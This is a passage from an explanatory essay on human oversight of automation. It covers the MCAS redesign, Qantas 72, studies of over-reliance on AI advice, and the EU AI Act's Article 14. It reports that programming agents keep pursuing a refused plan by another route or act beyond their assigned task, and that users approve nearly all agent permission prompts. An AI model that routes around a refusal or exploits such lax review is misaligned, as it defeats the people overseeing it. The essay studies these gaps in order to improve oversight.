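100 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.1,

even with no extra training. The 99 percent is an assumption, but a monitor that caught only 60 percent would still do better than the training.

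The ranking has exceptions. Limiting the automation's power is safe only if the automation can safely do nothing. Uber kept its test car from braking hard when a collision was imminent, partly because it feared false alarms, which left the distracted operator as the only protection.

### The redesigned MCAS

After the crashes, the FAA required that safe flight after a stabilizer failure be "not dependent on the timeliness of the flightcrew". Boeing's original assessment had assumed that the crew would respond in time. The table lists the main changes, as the FAA described them in 2020, and the failures they address.

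| Failure in the original design or its support | Change | Who still has to act |
|---|---|---|
| One false vane reading could trigger MCAS | MCAS compares both vanes and shuts off if they disagree | Nobody |
| MCAS could start again after the pilot trimmed | One activation for each rise in angle of attack | Nobody |
| Repeated commands could overpower the elevator | A limit on total stabilizer movement | A pilot, using the column normally |
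| Most aircraft gave no alert when the vanes disagreed | The alert works on every aircraft | A pilot |
| Procedures did not fit the failure | Eight new or revised checklists | A pilot |
| Pilots had not practiced for it | Training that includes simulator sessions | A pilot |
| Mechanics fitted a miscalibrated sensor | An independent check after repair | A mechanic |

MCAS now shuts off for the rest of the flight if the vanes differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time. The errors on the two accident flights, about 21 and 59 degrees, were far above this limit. Boeing chose 5.5 degrees because two healthy vanes on opposite sides of the fuselage can differ slightly, and a tighter limit would shut MCAS off needlessly.

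When the readings are closer together, the software takes the middle value of the two current readings and its own previous result. Suppose one vane reads a steady 4 degrees while the other swings between 3 and 7. If the previous result was 4, the middle value stays at 4 despite the swings.

Even with this comparison, MCAS can still end up depending on one sensor. If the aircraft's electronics detect an electrical fault in one vane, they discard its reading and MCAS continues with the other. The FAA considered a second, independent failure on the same flight extremely improbable, and if one occurred, MCAS could issue only one command of up to 2.5 degrees.

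MCAS also now activates only if the angle-of-attack reading rises past the threshold after the flaps are up and the pilot is flying by hand. On both accident flights, the false reading was already high before the crew retracted the flaps. This change alone would probably have kept MCAS from activating, unless the reading had dropped and risen again. Using the trim switches now pauses MCAS but no longer resets it to issue another command.

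The limit on total movement is a further backup. The software stores the stabilizer's position when MCAS first activates, and disables MCAS if the stabilizer moves too far from that position. The pilots can then hold the aircraft level with the column alone, without the trim or cutout switches. Boeing (2019) likewise promised that pilots would always be able to override MCAS with the column.

The review also found that a rare fault inside a flight control computer, which had played no part in the crashes, could have caused a runaway stabilizer that the crew would have had to counter in time. Boeing made each of the two computers check the other's trim commands. If the two computers disagree for a total of one second, the healthy one takes over. At MCAS's usual speed, the stabilizer moves only about 0.27 degrees in that time.

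With MCAS off, the control column becomes lighter near a stall than the rules allow. But pilots rarely fly that close to a stall, and in Boeing and FAA tests the aircraft's basic stall behavior met the rules with or without MCAS. "Off" is therefore a reasonably safe state for MCAS.

The new runaway stabilizer checklist covers intermittent movement that is wrong for the flight conditions, which is what the Lion Air crews saw. Pilots must now memorize steps to control speed with the thrust levers and relieve column force with electric trim. The checklist includes a note that slowing down makes the hand crank easier to turn. The Ethiopian crew needed this advice, although a checklist can't ensure that a crew under the same pressure will follow it.

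### The dispute over crew alerts

A false vane reading can no longer easily set off MCAS, but on the aircraft that returned to service in 2020 it could still start the stick shaker and produce false speed warnings. The NTSB had asked for cockpit tools that show crews which failure matters most. Most modern airliners have a central display that lists faults in order of urgency. The 737 relies more on separate lights and messages, so the crew has to work out how they are related.

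Boeing did not get the MAX 7 and MAX 10, the smallest and largest versions, certified before the 2020 law's alerting requirement took effect in December 2022. It sought an exemption, arguing that pilots who moved between MAX versions would be safer if all of them had the same alerts. The American Airlines pilots' union disagreed, saying that trained crews could handle the difference and would identify failures better with a modern alerting system. Families of the crash victims also opposed the exemption.

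Congress settled the matter by applying the requirement only to airliners whose manufacturers applied for certification on or after December 27, 2020, which exempted both versions. In return, it required two safety features across the whole MAX fleet, as the FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025) explains. One is a "synthetic enhanced" angle-of-attack system, which adds a calculated value to the readings from the vanes. The other lets pilots shut off stall and overspeed warnings.

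When two angle-of-attack vanes disagree, their readings alone don't show which is wrong. A third value can help identify the faulty vane, so the aircraft can suppress the warnings it would cause. In Boeing's *Certification progress reported on 737 MAX models, 777-9* (2026), a company pilot described this system as a step toward reducing confusing cockpit cues. The switch for silencing warnings is a weaker protection because a pilot must first decide that the warning is false, and may be wrong.

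The FAA certified the MAX 7 on August 3, 2026, and said it had required changes to the flight-control software and crew alerts (FAA, 2026). It certified the MAX 10 on October 20, and Boeing expected to begin deliveries within months, according to AVweb's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*.

The MAX 10's approval triggered two deadlines. From October 2027, the FAA may not issue an airworthiness certificate for a newly built MAX without the two features or their equivalents. From October 2029, no MAX may operate without them. Some aircraft may therefore fly without them until October 2029, 11 years after the Lion Air crash.

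The compromise is better than a simple exemption because it requires the new features on all MAX aircraft already in service. The original deadline applied to new certifications, so it would have done nothing for those aircraft. But the new features deal mainly with false angle-of-attack and speed warnings. If an unrelated fault sets off a confusing group of alerts, a MAX crew still won't have the general help that the 2020 law was meant to provide.

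### Qantas 72: three sensors and a false dive

On October 7, 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when one of its three air data units began sending brief false values. These units supply the flight control computers with measurements such as airspeed and angle of attack. The computers use angle of attack for envelope protection, which keeps a pilot from taking the aircraft beyond safe limits. The computers responded to the false values by pushing the nose down. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), at least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously.

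The aircraft had the redundancy that the original MCAS lacked. Its computers compared all three angle-of-attack values and normally used the average of the first two. If either strayed far from the other values, the computers ignored the new data and used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. This filtered out a single spike, but if another arrived 1.2 seconds after the first, just as the stored value expired, the computers could act on it.

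The other two units worked normally throughout. Airbus's reviews, safety assessment and tests in the early 1990s had not revealed the flaw. The faulty unit labeled its false angle-of-attack values as valid, and its built-in tests were not designed to catch this kind of error.

The aircraft pitched down hard enough to throw almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling. The captain pulled back on his sidestick immediately, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. The controls then worked normally. The aircraft dropped 690 feet in all, and a second, milder dive followed less than three minutes after the first. The ATSB report also describes constant stall and overspeed warnings that the crew could not silence and found seriously distracting. This supports the new requirement for a way to shut off such warnings on the MAX.

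The investigators judged the crew's response timely and appropriate. A faster pilot could hardly have prevented the injuries, because the computers' command lasted less than two seconds. Seat belts would have prevented many of the injuries, but at least 60 seated passengers had not fastened theirs. Seat belts are a good example of error-tolerant design because, once fastened, they protect passengers without anyone having to react.

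The bureau classed the outcome as hazardous, not catastrophic, and thought it very unlikely that the flaw could have caused anything worse. The flaw had changed the flight path on only one flight in more than 28 million hours on the A330 and the related A340, within the limit of one per 10 million hours for a hazardous failure. That record is reassuring, but it does not prove that the true rate was within the limit. Even if the true rate were about one per 6 million hours, which is above the limit, there would be a 5 percent chance of seeing no more than one such event in that time.

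According to ATSB (2011), Airbus issued an interim crew procedure eight days after the accident and later redesigned the calculation so that bad data from any one unit could not affect it. The redesign did not depend on pilots reacting faster.

Redundancy can also fail when sensors share a cause of failure. Seven weeks after the Qantas accident, an Airbus A320 crashed off Perpignan, France, during a test flight, killing all seven people on board. Water had frozen in two of its three angle-of-attack vanes and stuck them at nearly the same angle. The two wrong readings agreed, and the stall protection did not work when the crew slowed the aircraft to test it. Comparing two vanes on the MAX would not catch this kind of failure. A calculated value may catch it if it does not depend on the same faulty data.

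### Who should have the last word

Airbus's envelope protection sets hard limits, which a pilot cannot exceed however far he moves the stick. On its fly-by-wire airliners, such as the 777, Boeing has generally preferred soft limits, which a pilot can exceed by pulling harder.

The case for hard limits is that people make large errors under stress. With them, a pilot who suddenly sees a mountain ahead can pull all the way back and get nearly the steepest climb the aircraft can manage, without judging how close he is to a stall. Lacagnina's *Sustained Stall* links the stall of Air France 447, also an A330, to the loss of this protection.

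Qantas 72 is an argument for letting pilots override the automation. The captain knew that the dive was wrong, which the computers had not detected, yet his command had no effect for two seconds. The false MCAS commands were worse in this respect because they came back after the pilots had corrected them.

Accident counts cannot settle the question. A false dive leaves injured passengers and an official report, but when envelope protection prevents a stall, the flight may continue and few people hear about it. The balance also depends on data quality, because a hard limit is only as reliable as the measurements it uses. Withdrawing protection as soon as the data become doubtful is dangerous too, because it gives the pilot full authority when he knows least, as happened on Air France 447.

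Automation can reasonably have final authority over a command that is brief, small and supported by independent measurements. The case for letting a person cancel a command gets stronger as the command becomes larger and more persistent. The redesigned MCAS fits this reasoning fairly well because pilots can override it, but the aircraft should remain controllable even if they are slow to do so.

### Remedies for people who must still judge

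A physician using a diagnostic AI cannot leave every decision to a monitor or a hard limit, so researchers have tested ways to help people notice wrong advice.

Designers can make people think before they see a system's answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos asked 199 people to replace ingredients in meals to cut carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI. Some had to decide before seeing its suggestion, some had to wait for it, and others saw it only if they asked. Together, these designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than simple explanations did, but did not eliminate it. People liked the most effective designs least, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most.

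It is less clear that deciding first helps experts. In the 2026 trial cited by *AI Consilium*, AI helped physicians whether they decided before or after seeing its advice, but an average score does not show how well they resisted wrong advice, especially if most of the advice was right. Deciding first also takes up some of the time a hospital hopes to save with AI.

Showing how confident the AI is takes less of the user's time. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that people who read language models' usual explanations overestimated how often the models were right. Longer explanations made people more confident even though the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's internal confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The 2026 trial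 of nudges for physicians, described earlier, is consistent with this, but it combined an accuracy rating with a general reminder, so the contribution of each is unknown.

A system's confidence rating helps only if it is lower when the system is wrong. The Qantas air data unit marked false values as valid, and an AI that reports high confidence in a wrong answer could mislead its user in the same way. A separate check is safer than a system's rating of itself, but somebody has to build and maintain it.

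Having an AI explain its answers has produced mixed results. For *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 308 people answer questions with a language model's help. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, whether right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. But the physicians in Chanda's experiment usually gave up a correct answer when a source seemed to support the AI's mistake.

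*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) offers a plausible reason for the mixed results. People solved mazes with an AI's help, and explanations reduced overreliance when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze. An explanation that only sounds sensible doesn't make checking easier. For a physician, a link to the exact passage in a guideline is probably more useful than another paragraph of reasoning.

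Experiencing failures in training can also help, as Bahner's study of fault diagnosis found, but the effect may be narrow. In *Experience of Automation Failures in Training* (2016), Juergen Sauer, Alain Chavaillaz and David Wastell trained 45 people on a simulated process plant and tested them a week later. Those who had trained with automation that missed faults were still very likely to accept a wrong diagnosis. Training would therefore have to include each important kind of failure, which takes more time and still leaves out failures nobody has foreseen.

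The usual remedy for drivers is a system that checks whether they are paying attention. Sensors in the steering wheel can detect hands, and cameras can follow the eyes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reported in 2024 on 14 people who drove a Tesla for a month and received 3,858 attention reminders while using Autopilot. About half came when the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but was not moving it enough for the sensor to detect. Drivers soon learned to respond before the warnings escalated, but this does not mean they watched the road more closely.

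Driver-monitoring cameras are harder to fool than sensors that respond to a nudge of the wheel, but they cannot detect whether a driver understands what he sees. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Trent Victor and colleagues tested 76 people on a track in a car that steered itself very reliably. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and the researchers had told them about the system's limits, but 21 of them (28 percent) still hit an obstacle while looking at it. Many seem to have expected the car to deal with it.

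Better monitoring might have made the Uber operator look up in time, but it would not have helped the drivers in Victor's experiment. A car can better protect people in both situations if it brakes for obstacles itself and slows down when the driver ignores its warnings. This brings back the problem of false alarms, because a car that stops without good reason on a highway may be hit from behind.

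## Human oversight as a legal requirement for AI

Engineers can often choose how much a system depends on human supervision, but the European Union will soon require supervision for some uses of AI. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies this requirement to "high-risk" systems, such as programs that rank job applicants, assess borrowers or form part of a medical device.

### What Article 14 requires

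The Act divides responsibility between a system's provider, usually the company that developed it, and its deployer, the organization that uses it. *Article 14*, available from the European Commission, requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The aim is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting.

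Article 14(4) lists what the overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". In the examples, a hypothetical bank employee checks a program's loan decisions.

| Clause | What the overseer must be able to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for malfunctions | She knows that the program is unreliable for people with foreign credit histories |
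| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | She knows that she may be tempted to accept a score without reading the file |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | She knows whether "80" is a chance of repayment or a rank among applicants |
| (d) | Decline to use the system, or override or reverse its output | She can approve a loan that the program rejected |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | She can suspend automatic rejections, and applications then wait for a person |

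A stop button alone is not enough to meet the requirement for a safe state. On Ethiopian 302, the cutout switches stopped MCAS but did not leave the aircraft in a safe state.

The clause on automation bias is weaker because people can be aware of a tendency and still give in to it. Skitka's training experiment suggests that a bank's employees could learn about the bias and still miss what the program fails to flag. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) found the clause out of place, since exhaustion, poor motivation and other biases can also undermine oversight.

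Deployers have duties too. Article 26(2) requires them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

Article 14(5) adds a rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that picks out a face in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive this check as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match may lead to someone being detained. Separate verification matters because Skitka's pairs of students, who worked together, did no better than students working alone. Even separate reviewers may make the same mistake if both see the software's match before they compare the faces.

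An amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed the application of Article 14 without changing its wording, the National Law Review reports. For systems that the Act lists by their use, including employment, education, credit and law enforcement, the date moved from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027. For AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices, it is now August 2, 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

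Lawmakers wanted the extra time so that technical standards and other support would be ready, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. In 2024 Sterz and colleagues described the work on standards as at an early stage, limited to a few general guidelines. A provider that follows an official standard will be presumed to comply, but a court may still have to decide whether oversight was effective in a particular case.

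Article 14 does not specify how many errors an overseer should catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) discusses tests ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments. A checklist can confirm that the loan program has an override button, but only an experiment can show whether employees use it on the right applications.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

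Sterz and colleagues propose that a person can oversee a system effectively only if she meets four conditions:

- **Causal power.** She can change the outcome. A stop button that does nothing gives her no power.
- **Epistemic access.** She knows enough about the situation, the risk and the available remedies.
- **Self-control.** She can choose an action and carry it out. Someone whose job is so dull that her mind inevitably wanders fails this condition, however conscientious she is.
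- **Fitting intentions.** She wants to reduce the risk.

In their view, a person with power, knowledge and self-control is also morally responsible for the result, so an organization that withholds one of these from an overseer cannot fairly put all the blame on that person. People's sense of responsibility seems to work similarly. In a drone experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between themselves and a crash.

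Article 14 covers power and knowledge fairly well but barely addresses intentions. It also omits the system's input, although a blurred scan or a mistyped age may explain a wrong answer. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that designers cannot prevent bad intentions but can make good ones more likely by making the work motivating.

The table applies the conditions to an AI tool that marks suspected cancers on mammograms, and to an AI agent that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer, asking permission as it goes.

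| Condition | Mammography tool | Programming agent |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Strong for each patient, weaker over the tool itself | Partial, because the agent may try another route |
| Epistemic access | Good for the image, often poor for the tool's typical mistakes | Poor if the prompt omits the command's effects |
| Self-control | Weakens with fatigue and time pressure | Weakens as prompts accumulate |
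| Fitting intentions | Usually good, but speed competes with checking | Mixed, because the user also wants to finish the job |

A radiologist can recall a patient whom the tool has cleared. But if she suspects that it regularly misses one type of tumor, she needs someone at the hospital who can investigate and suspend it. Sterz and colleagues note that physicians with more expertise in a disease may recognize wrong diagnoses more easily. In the British breast screening study described earlier, however, trained readers found far fewer cancers when the tool missed them, although they could see the images and overrule it.

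The radiologist also has two roles, using the tool to make decisions and checking it. Sterz and colleagues warn that such roles can conflict. A hospital may have bought the tool to save time, but careful checking takes time. If the radiologist has to write a report only when she overrides the tool, she also has a reason to agree with it.

The programmer's position is worse, because refusing a command may not stop the agent from pursuing the same plan another way. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, but the agent continued with another approach, and the person could not tell whether it was still staying within the boundary. A prompt may also omit what the user needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a setup script, which looks routine but authorizes whatever code the script contains. Of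 the 290 reports about agents and files that the paper examined, 105 involved a weakness in user review. In 80 of these the user had allowed actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, so a few had both problems.

These conditions are more useful for identifying bad oversight than for confirming good oversight. By definition, an overseer's knowledge is sufficient if it enables her to reduce the risk, and establishing that requires measuring how many errors she catches, not just reading her job description.

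### How often people approve an agent's requests

The most direct figures come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which reports that users approve 97 percent of the programming agent's permission prompts. Anthropic had previously reported 93 percent, according to Resilient Cyber.

Careful reviewers can have a high approval rate. If 97 of every 100 commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 97. Users reject 39 percent of Claude Code's plans, which suggests that they examine plans more closely than commands, but plans may also need changes more often than single commands.

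Anthropic had a research vendor run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Some of that drop may reflect differences between testers, since those who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner.

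Anthropic published the result in support of replacing most prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that human review was weak. The testers also had less to lose than programmers at work, because the code was not theirs. But people who know they are being evaluated usually take more care, and the command was supposed to be obvious.

A calculation shows how little such review may achieve. Suppose one command in 10,000 is dangerous and a programmer stops 13.6 percent of the dangerous ones. For each one he stops, he has to answer

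10,000 ÷ 0.136 ≈ 74,000 prompts.

At five seconds a prompt, that is about 100 hours of work. It might be worthwhile if the command would have destroyed a company's records, but many people evidently decide it is not. A quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. *Let the Agent Do It?* cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving, so a company should not take it as a sign of growing trust.

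Showing people fewer prompts may help them concentrate on the important ones. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes a user study in which an automated reviewer sorted 18 actions in advance. The reviewer allowed eight and referred ten to the user, including all seven that went beyond the assigned task. This raised the share of prompts that deserved suspicion from 39 to 70 percent. But if the reviewer wrongly allows a dangerous action, nobody sees it.

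### Whether a person improves an AI's decisions

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reports differences in performance as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two groups in standard deviations, a measure of the usual spread of scores within a group.

People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64. But they did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.23 (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The result depended strongly on which of the two was better. When people were better alone, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better alone, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. Three tests of one AI system's accuracy would have to be read with the same caution, but two tasks from a single study show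 the pattern:

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, giving a person the final say does more harm as AI systems become better at the task than the people who oversee them. Showing people explanations or the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average.

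This does not show that oversight is useless. The experiments measured average performance, whereas an overseer's job may be to prevent a rare disaster or protect someone's rights. The results also varied widely between experiments. The comparison is demanding, because an organization may not know in advance whether the person or the AI will do better. Most of the experiments asked people to make the final decision after seeing the AI's advice, so they provide little evidence about other ways of dividing the work.

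There is a more direct test of human oversight for discrimination, one of the main risks that Article 14 addresses. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions. Some received recommendations from an AI programmed to be fair, and others from a generic AI that discriminated. The professionals followed the advice in 55 percent of cases, whether or not it was biased. The fair AI reduced gender bias but did not eliminate it, according to the European Commission (2025).

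An earlier account from the European Commission (2024) describes the professionals as having largely ignored the AI, so this was not automation bias. If each decision had two options, someone who paid no attention to the advice would still match it about half the time. The problem was that the professionals resisted unfair advice no more than fair advice. In interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness, which is a failure of fitting intentions in Sterz's sense.

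Even a well-meaning overseer may be unable to see discrimination in a single case. Suppose a program rejects 30 of 100 qualified women and 20 of 100 equally qualified men. An employee reviewing one rejected woman cannot tell whether the program would have accepted her if she were a man. To find the bias, the bank or a regulator has to compare the totals.

### Green's case against relying on overseers

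Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasized human discretion and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. His argument against such policies has six steps:

1. Governments permit the use of risky algorithms on condition that a person oversees the decisions.
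2. The condition protects the public only if overseers can recognize and correct the algorithm's mistakes.
3. Most evidence suggests that people cannot do this reliably.
4. The risks that led governments to require oversight therefore remain.
5. The requirement nevertheless reassures officials and the public, so it makes flawed systems look acceptable.
6. It also shifts responsibility from the leaders and vendors who chose the system to the employees who operate it.

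Human overseers can fail by trusting an algorithm too much or by overriding it badly. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several US jurisdictions often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and were often harsher toward Black defendants than toward white defendants with the same risk score. Green acknowledges an exception in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. That exception is a reason to test each oversight arrangement instead of assuming that it will fail.

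Green uses *State v. Loomis* to show how oversight can legitimize a doubtful system. In that case, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a program's prediction of reoffending as long as they kept their discretion. Green argues that if the court did not trust the program without a judge's discretion, it had little evidence for trusting the program with that discretion. The case shows the court using oversight to justify the program's use, but it is harder to show that the court would have rejected the program without oversight.

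Detroit police wrongfully arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. The officers share the blame because they could have checked the match, but they had not chosen the system. Elish's term "moral crumple zone" describes this pattern, in which blame for a system's failure falls on people who had limited control over it.

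One reply to Green is that human involvement lets people contest decisions. An applicant who appeals can point to a fact the program missed, and the reviewer can focus on that complaint, unlike an employee checking hundreds of routine cases. Green objects that appeals are slow and burden people the decision has already harmed. This is a good reason not to rely on appeals alone, but most of his evidence about poor overrides comes from routine decisions and may not apply to a reviewer with new information.

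Overseers may also be worth having if they stop rare, gross errors. An overseer who spoils 50 ordinary decisions for every disaster she prevents is still useful if a disaster does more harm than 50 ordinary mistakes. Researchers in The Parliament Magazine point out that people have successfully taken over from autonomous cars and corrected bad advice in child welfare cases. But they report that people in their experiment did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, and they want the law to require tests of oversight. Anthropic's testers mostly approved a command that was supposed to be plainly dangerous, so even gross errors may go unnoticed.

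Green still wants algorithms supervised, but he proposes that institutions do more of the supervising. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify its use in writing, show by experiment that people can oversee it, and obtain public approval. The agency would then keep monitoring how employees use the system. This monitoring would catch problems that no individual can see, such as the bank's unequal rejection rates. But institutions can also fail, as the FAA did with MCAS.

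The AI Act is closer to Green's proposal than a rule that only required a person in the loop would be. Article 14 directs oversight particularly at risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, and it requires that people be able to oversee the system "effectively". The law will address much of his criticism if courts and standards bodies take that word to require evidence, but nearly all of it will still apply if they accept a checklist.

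### What carries over from aviation

Boeing tested pilots' responses to MCAS without the alarms that a faulty sensor would cause. A hospital would make a similar mistake if it tested radiologists on a few images in a quiet room and then gave them a full day's list. A provider that extends an AI system to new tasks also needs to retest the overseers, because they may not recognize the mistakes the system makes on those tasks.

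Other parts of aviation's approach are harder to copy. Pilots hold licenses, train on a particular type of aircraft and practice handling failures in a simulator, whereas a recruiter may begin supervising hiring software after a short briefing. Cockpit procedures change slowly, but a provider can update an AI model several times a year, so what an overseer has learned about its errors may go out of date.

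The aviation industry also learns from its failures because crashes are conspicuous and investigators publish their findings. Unfair rejections by a lending program are harder to notice, and the borrowers may never find out why they were refused. The AI Act has rules on sharing information about serious incidents, but people can only report the incidents they notice.

In some respects, overseeing AI is easier than flying a plane. A loan officer can take another day to review a difficult application, and a programmer can restore deleted files from a backup. Providers can therefore make many actions reversible instead of expecting people to catch every mistake in time.

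Oversight of widely used software is also easier to test. Few pilots took part in Boeing's simulator tests of MCAS, whereas Anthropic's experiment was large enough to estimate the testers' true refusal rate at between about 12 and 16 percent. Regulators could reasonably ask for similar evidence about high-risk AI, gathered from the people who will oversee it.
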